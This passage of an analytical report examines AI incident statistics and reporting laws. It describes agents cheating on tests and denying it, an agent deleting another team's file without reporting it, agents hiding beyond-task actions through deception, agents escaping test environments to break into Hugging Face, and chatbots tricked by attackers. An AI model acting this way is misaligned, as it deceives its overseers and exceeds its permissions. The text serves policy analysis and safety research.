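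The European Commission treated the disclosures as falling under its AI Act, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported its first steps in mid-October. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By 6 December the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. Formal investigations could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

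Frontier developers also have more money and expertise for preventing incidents. The AI security startup Gray Swan publishes test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including attempts to get round models' safeguards and obtain help with chemical weapons. Single attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

Low figures per attempt are less reassuring when an attacker keeps trying:

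**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)**

If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a company can block the account. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor for misuse and intervene, which the developer of a downloadable model can't do.

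But monitoring can also make a company look worse, since it uncovers misuse that a less careful competitor would miss. Laws that require incident reports only from frontier developers could also make those developers look worse.

Some of these routes raise the number of incidents and others lower it, and we don't know by how much. So we can't tell from the routes alone whether frontier developers have a higher or lower incident rate than other companies.

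### Does harm increase with capability?

Hoffmann concluded that, to date, "risk of harm correlates only weakly with model capabilities," which goes against the idea that frontier AI is the main source of harm. Regulators often use computing power as a stand-in for a model's capability. In Hoffmann's view, this misses much of the risk from simpler systems, and the context in which people design, test and use a system matters more.

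The evidence consists largely of good examples, including two involving systems that were nowhere near the frontier. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to catch people who sat English exams on behalf of immigrants. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have made it obvious that it didn't work. Human reviewers still declared more than half of those tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people made errors affecting more than 19% of them.

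These cases prove that a system doesn't have to be powerful to cause serious harm. But Hoffmann didn't score each system's capability and compare it with the amount of harm it did, so the cases don't establish a weak statistical correlation between the two. The sample also contains only incidents, so it leaves out systems that were in use and caused no incidents.

An invented example shows why the missing systems matter.

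| Invented example | Simple systems | Powerful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 1,000 | 10 |
| Incidents | 100 | 20 |
| Incidents per system | 0.1 | 2 |
| Total uses | 1 billion | 10 billion |
| Incidents per billion uses | 100 | 2 |

Simple systems cause five in six of the incidents here, so a random sample of incidents would consist mostly of theirs. Yet the average powerful system has 20 times as many incidents as the average simple one. Per use, however, simple systems cause 50 times as many incidents as powerful ones. All three comparisons are consistent with the same list of incidents.

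Hoffmann published in October 2025, and many of the AIID's incidents happened before powerful chatbots and agents were widely available, so the finding could be outdated. Several prominent incidents of 2026 suggest that it still holds, at least for most recorded harm. People had been making fake nude images with free software for years before Grok did it, but X let anyone request them in a public reply. The robotaxi that passed a school bus in Austin was a specialised system, and a human had given it a wrong answer.

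Meta's support chatbot is a similar case. In April 2026 hackers got it to reset passwords and skip identity checks on Instagram accounts, including an old account of the Obama White House. Meta had given the chatbot the power to change who controlled an account, and it was easy to trick. The attack didn't require the chatbot to be unusually capable.

Other incidents of 2026 do depend on advanced abilities. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agent both knowingly went beyond its task and used deception to hide what it had done. An exam-checking program or a care algorithm can't do that. These incidents, like those in which agents left test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, require systems that can carry out long tasks and find ways around obstacles.

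Such cases are still a tiny part of the record. In the first eight months of 2026, the AIM added about a hundred times as many incidents and hazards as the whole list of 44. The databases may be missing many cases, though, because most misbehaviour by agents happens on users' own computers and never makes the news. The 3,607 complaints in Reward Hacking in the Wild suggest that such misbehaviour is common. But most of those complaints probably come from programmers, who are among the heaviest users of agents and the most likely to describe a failure in public.

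CSET's finding therefore still fits most recorded incidents but no longer covers all the important kinds. Capability could also affect the severity of incidents more than their number. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes but do far more damage when it makes one. Testing this would require data on the severity of each incident, the capability of the system and how much the system is used, and no study has combined them.

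### Tests under equal conditions

A laboratory test avoids two of the main problems with incident counts. Every model gets the same tasks, so exposure is equal, and the testers examine every run, so fame doesn't affect what they record. Any large difference in the results should therefore come mostly from the models.

Gray Swan published such a comparison in December 2026. It measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the software that scores its work or crossing a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) says the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

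| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates, out of 20, all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic, even though these are two of the companies with the most recorded incidents. The four open-weight models, which anyone can download, cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

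Small differences between the top models mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, however, is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the industry because it sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy.

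Results vary widely between models from the same company. Google has the third and last models in the table, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A company's average would therefore depend heavily on which of its models people use. The newer models from Google and Anthropic also cheated much less than their older ones, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more.

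The ranking changes with the type of test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. A model that rarely cheats on its own can still obey an attacker, so no single rate measures how safe a model is overall.

The leading companies' models do worse on other tests of cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked. Both sets of results can be true, because a model can cheat rarely across varied office and programming tasks and still cheat on hard tasks where a shortcut is the easiest way to succeed.

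An agent's behaviour also depends on what the agents around it do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A cheating rate measured in agents working alone could therefore be far too low for a business that runs hundreds of them together.

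Even an accurate cheating rate wouldn't measure how often agents cause harm. Gray Swan's scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, while many everyday tasks don't. An agent that fakes a test result may waste an hour of a programmer's time, or none if the programmer notices. In Reward Hacking in the Wild, about 79% of the reported misbehaviour did negligible or minor damage, and 3.4% was severe. These figures cover only misbehaviour that people chose to complain about, so the shares for all misbehaviour may differ.

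Cawley (2026), in *'A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems'*, reports the argument that minor cheating is a warning about how models may behave in more serious situations. Some support comes from Anthropic research, cited by Faisal, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. This makes the test useful for comparing models and deciding which need closer supervision, but a 50.9% cheating rate doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

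The number of incidents also depends on how much people use each model. Suppose one model cheats in 0.8% of runs and customers run it 100 million times, while another cheats in 62.8% of runs and customers run it a million times. If the rates in practice matched those in the test, the first would cheat 800,000 times and the second 628,000. The company whose model has the lower cheating rate would have more cases of cheating, and probably more news coverage.

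## What must be reported by law, and can the official figures be compared?

Incident-reporting laws could remove some of the bias in news-based databases, because the companies they cover must report a harm even if no journalist would write about it. At the end of 2026, though, these laws were little help in comparing countries, because they applied to different companies and events, many countries had none, and no regulator appears to have published a total.

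Where no law clearly applies, the company decides what to disclose. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics, OpenAI waited a month, then sent an email to a general public inbox.

### The main laws

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | In force |
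|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | Authority of the member state where it happened | Nothing required | In practice December 2027 or August 2028 |
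| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The same four outcomes | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | EU AI Office, sometimes national authorities too | Nothing required | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Yearly anonymised summary | January 2026 |
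| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report | January 2027 |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Sector regulator and police, or provincial internet regulator | Nothing required | November 2025 |
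| China, generative AI rules | Providers of public generative AI services | Illegal content or illegal use | Promptly | The relevant authorities | Nothing required | August 2023 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of very large models | No duty for single incidents, but they must run a system to monitor and handle them | None per incident | Ministry of Science and ICT, which receives the results | Nothing required | January 2026 |
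| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Nobody | None | None | None | Nothing required | 2025 |
| India, CERT-In directions | Companies and public bodies | Cybersecurity incidents, including attacks on AI systems | 6 hours | CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency | No separate AI total | 2022 |

Of the EU's two reporting duties, Article 73 depends on a system's purpose and covers AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, as well as AI built into regulated products. Article 55 covers only the largest general-purpose models, judged by how powerful they are.

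Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the deadlines for those, so it will probably produce few reports before the new dates. The European Parliament adopted a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI in June 2026 (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The package moved the main deadline for standalone high-risk systems back by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and gave other high-risk systems until August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*).

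Much of the detail on Article 55 is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that OpenAI and other developers have signed. Signatories promise a first report within two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also consider near misses when they reassess their risks. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that near misses appear three times in the Code and nowhere in the Act. Developers therefore track a much wider set of events than they report.

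California's term "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers a break-in to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. A catastrophe means a single incident, of certain listed kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with a 72-hour deadline like New York's. It takes effect at the beginning of 2027, according to Fischer and Presta.

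No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents escape containment. A House bill from June 2026, H.R. 9333, would set out a path to federal reporting. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. One of the eleven covers incident reporting and outside audits for advanced developers. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would override the reporting rules in all three states, which could end the state figures soon after they began.

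### Does China have an AI-specific reporting law?

In their 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues list the EU, California and, from 2027, New York as requiring AI-specific incident reports. They say that nowhere else required or even encouraged such reports in May 2026. That conflicts with *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which says that China, as well as the EU, had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025.

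The disagreement depends on how "AI-specific" and "incident" are defined. China's generative AI rules apply only to AI, and they require companies to tell the authorities about illegal content and illegal use. If those count as incidents, China belongs on the list, and its rules came before California's. But the rules cover what a model produces and what customers do with it. If a chatbot gave legal but wrong medical advice that seriously hurt someone, the rules would not clearly require the company to report it. Mengesha and colleagues are right if an AI-specific law must cover harm that an AI system causes by failing.

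China's cybersecurity rules apply to networks of all kinds and cover incidents caused by attacks, faulty software or accidents. An AI failure could qualify if it did enough damage to a network or its data, but the duty to report would be the same if no AI were involved. India's directions are also a general cybersecurity law, but their list of reportable incidents includes attacks on AI and machine learning systems.

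South Korea's AI law requires developers of very large models to monitor and handle safety incidents and to send the ministry the results of their safety work. It doesn't require them to report each incident, so it doesn't contradict Mengesha and colleagues, but a Korean regulator could still learn about many incidents from those results.

Their claim about voluntary reporting is harder to defend, because India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 recommend a national database of AI incidents, which is at least a form of encouragement.

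### One failure under each law

A hypothetical case shows how much these differences matter. Suppose it is 2029 and the laws in the table are in force unchanged. Several countries use software built on an American frontier model to rank emergency calls by urgency, and a faulty update makes it rank strokes last. One patient each in France, Germany, California, New York, China, South Korea, Japan and India suffers serious brain damage because an ambulance arrives late.

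The middle column of the table below gives the likely number of reports. In the last column, the injuries are the same, but hackers caused them by altering the model's weights.

| Law | Faulty update | Hackers altered the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | 2 (France and Germany) | 2 |
| EU, Article 55 | 1 | 1 |
| California | 0 | 1 |
| New York | 0 | 1 |
| China | Probably 0 | Depends on the severity grade |
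| South Korea | 0 | 1, under its general law on network intrusions |
| Japan | 0 | 0 under its AI law |
| India | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **About 7** |

The faulty update produces reports only in the EU, where two injured patients lead to three reports. The software company must report to the authority of each member state where somebody was hurt, and the model's developer must report to the AI Office. The same fault could produce 28 reports if it injured someone in all 27 member states. An analyst could remove the duplicates if the reports shared an identifier, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, the two kinds of report go to different parts of the EU system, and nobody has a mandate to consolidate them.

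The Californian patient's injury isn't a reportable incident under California's law, because the model made a bad mistake while doing the job it was given, and no break-in, loss of control or deception was involved. The same would probably be true if 60 patients were injured, because the state's definition of a catastrophe covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control.

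With the hackers involved, the number of reports more than doubles, although no one else is hurt. Security law is older and more widespread than AI law, so many places require an attack on an AI system to be reported but not an error by the same system. California's reporting duty also seems to apply wherever the victim lives, so the state would still have a record if the hackers had injured only the French patient.

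An injury can also be left out of the AI figures because another law covers it. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 explains that one event can trigger duties under several EU laws and describes how the Act limits the overlap. For AI in medical devices, the Act requires Article 73 reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries are reported to the medical device authorities under separate rules. If the emergency software were legally a medical device, the two Article 73 reports would not be in the AI count.

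### What happened with Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

OpenAI, a Californian company, notified the EU authorities of the breach, so the best-known AI incident of the year is in the EU's official records. But Californian officials said that it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026.

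Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act required the breach to be reported. Fischer and Presta doubt that it fits the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it didn't lead to death or injury, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

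Outsiders can't even tell how many reports OpenAI has filed. In May 2026, its agents took over a German website and used it as a discussion forum. When this came out in September, a Commission spokesperson said it had received an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Hennis took this to mean a report about the website. But eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face incident, not the one involving the German website. OpenAI had also filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry that independent researchers say its agents targeted in May.

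Euractiv's account is more likely to be right, because it separates the three events. The spokesperson may have been referring only to the Hugging Face report. If so, OpenAI filed one report for three known events, and Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. A company that interpreted the term more broadly could have filed three reports, and an official count would then have shown three times as many incidents.

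### Laws that bind only frontier developers

If a reporting law applies only to frontier developers, its figures can include incidents only from frontier developers. This is easy to forget when the figures are in a chart. The following example is invented.

| Invented example | Frontier developers | Other companies | Frontier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that happen | 100 | 900 | 10% |
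| Reports under a frontier-only law that companies obey 80% of the time | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Reports under a law for all companies that they obey 30% of the time | 30 | 270 | 10% |

The reports collected under the law with worse compliance correctly show who causes the harm. Better enforcement of the frontier-only law would bring its total closer to 100, but the frontier share would still be 100%. Under that law, the recording probability described earlier is zero for every other company, so no statistical adjustment can recover the number of incidents those companies had.

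The reasons for such laws are sensible. A few developers build the models that could do the most damage, and a small firm may not have the staff to handle reports. The bias matters only when someone uses the resulting figures to compare frontier developers with everyone else, or to compare the United States, where most frontier developers are based, with other countries.

The EU's Article 73 avoids this bias because it applies to high-risk systems from companies of any size. It should also catch some harms that newspapers miss. According to A&O Shearman, one example of a reportable breach of fundamental rights in the draft guidance is credit scoring that excludes people who live in certain places. This is very similar to the hypothetical case of the lender that penalised certain postcodes, a harm that would probably never reach a public database. But the provider still has to notice the pattern,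 and the guidance limits the duty to report to significant, large-scale interference with people's rights.

By 2029 the EU could therefore have many more officially reported AI incidents than the United States, even though American companies build far more of the leading models. That would reverse the ranking in today's news-based databases, and the difference in reporting laws would be enough to explain the reversal.

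Frontier-only laws can also make frontier developers look better than they are. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the American state laws. According to GovAI, the public has learned about recent cases from independent researchers, government testers, the companies that were attacked and the developers themselves. Its brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use, and requiring independent investigations of serious incidents. These changes would probably help the industry learn more from its failures, but they would also sharply increase the number of reports, even if nothing else changed.

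### The official totals so far

None of these laws seems to have led to a published total yet. California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a summary every year, starting from 1 January 2027. Individual reports stay confidential. The summaries will combine the incidents the office has reviewed and leave out details that would identify companies, so they won't show which developer had the most incidents.

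California's first summary may list very few incidents, or none. That would not mean that the state's AI companies had few incidents, since officials have already ruled that the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, so its first report on a full year can't appear before 2028.

In the EU, neither Article 73 nor Article 55 requires anyone to publish the incident reports. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office presented a "stocktaking" of technological developments, including incidents, to the Act's advisory forum on 16 November 2026. The briefing is of some use to the forum's members, but researchers can't calculate anything from it.

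China and India collect reports on cybersecurity incidents of every kind, so even if their official totals were public, someone would have to pick out the incidents that involve AI before comparing them.

### The OECD's common reporting framework

In February 2025, the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents (Perset, Aranda and Rispal). It lists 29 items that a report can include, with a smaller core that every report should have. Countries can add to the list or adapt it to their own laws.

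The items cover:

- what happened, when and where
- the type of harm and how severe it was
- who suffered it, and any effect on human rights or the environment
- the industry, and whether the system was part of critical infrastructure
- the system's data, model, task and degree of autonomy

No country appears to have made the framework its official reporting form, but it has influenced other work. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 aims to align EU incident monitoring with the framework wherever possible. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that this guidance doesn't apply to Article 55, for which the Commission has published a separate template. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the framework also led to work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body,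 and ISO, its international counterpart.

A shared reporting form would solve several of these problems. If every regulator recorded severity in the same way, analysts could compare deaths separately from corrected court filings. Recording where the harm occurred would settle many disputes about which country an incident belongs to. Consistent names and dates for the system involved would make it much easier to recognise when French, German and AI Office reports describe the same failure.

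A shared legal definition would not make people report incidents. European countries already share one for data breaches, and their reporting rates still differ more than a hundredfold.

Improving the incident form also wouldn't provide data on exposure, meaning how much AI is used, and this is the bigger gap for anyone who wants an incident rate. People fill in the form only when something goes wrong, so it can't show, for example, how many job applications AI handled without trouble.

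Exposure data would have to come from regular reports by every provider, including those with no incidents. California now requires such reports from commercial robotaxi fleets, but none of the laws in the first table requires a company to publish how much people use its AI in each country. Some of the data probably exist already, because the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice require providers to monitor their systems after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out, however, that neither specifies how to analyse the results. A monthly count of conversations by country would be enough to turn many raw totals for chatbots into rough rates.

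### Why the databases never joined up

Sean McGregor began work on the AIID in late 2018, expecting companies and governments to keep their own databases and share the contents. The organisation behind the AIID is called the Responsible AI Collaborative for that reason. Eight years later, McGregor writes that this federation of databases has not formed as the founders hoped.

According to McGregor, legal liability discourages companies from keeping incident records. A person who sues over a faulty product has to show that it did harm, and the best evidence could be the company's own incident file, which an American court can order it to hand over. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaiting the outcome. Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such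 as user complaints and bug reports, which contain much of the same information without describing anything as harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published detailed reports of their agents' break-ins. McGregor's account would predict this openness, because the disclosures carried less legal risk than most. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. The main American hacking law also requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. A better test of McGregor's account would be whether companies volunteer details of conversations that ended in a suicide.

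Governments face a political obstacle to publishing a list of AI harms, because it could increase the liabilities of powerful firms. They have long coordinated data on security flaws, which companies accept because it helps them defend themselves. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and add other harms once they have the capacity.

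This may be the most realistic way to get any official data. It would also introduce a new bias, like the one in the emergency-call example. Official records would mostly cover hacked and leaking systems, while wrongful arrests, bad medical advice and unfair credit scores would still appear only in the news-based databases. A country whose AI companies were often attacked would look worse than one whose AI made bad decisions about its own citizens.

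McGregor founded the AIID, so he is inclined to attribute the lack of partners to other people's reluctance. Other possible reasons are that the databases define incidents and group reports differently, and that matching their entries would take money and staff. These problems look easier to solve than liability, and a common form would help with them.

### How many countries are ready to report?

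The World Internet Conference report from November 2026 assessed 24 countries on 22 measures of readiness to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. In the more detailed results, the share was around a quarter, or about six countries. Roughly two thirds had stable arrangements for setting standards, and a similar share had them for spotting signs of risk.

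Cross-border sharing is also weak. Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for notifying others of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. A failure like the faulty emergency software could therefore injure people in several countries before their governments realised they had the same problem.

The assessment relies on public information up to 31 August 2026, so a country whose companies report to the government in confidence could score too low. Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and only three are lower-middle- or low-income, so the share with stable arrangements is probably smaller worldwide. The ratings show only whether arrangements exist, not how many incidents are reported through them.

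Even if the estimate is off by several countries, most of the 24 have no reliable official source of data on AI incidents. Their entries in an international table of official figures should be left blank, because zeros would make the countries that do collect reports look more dangerous.
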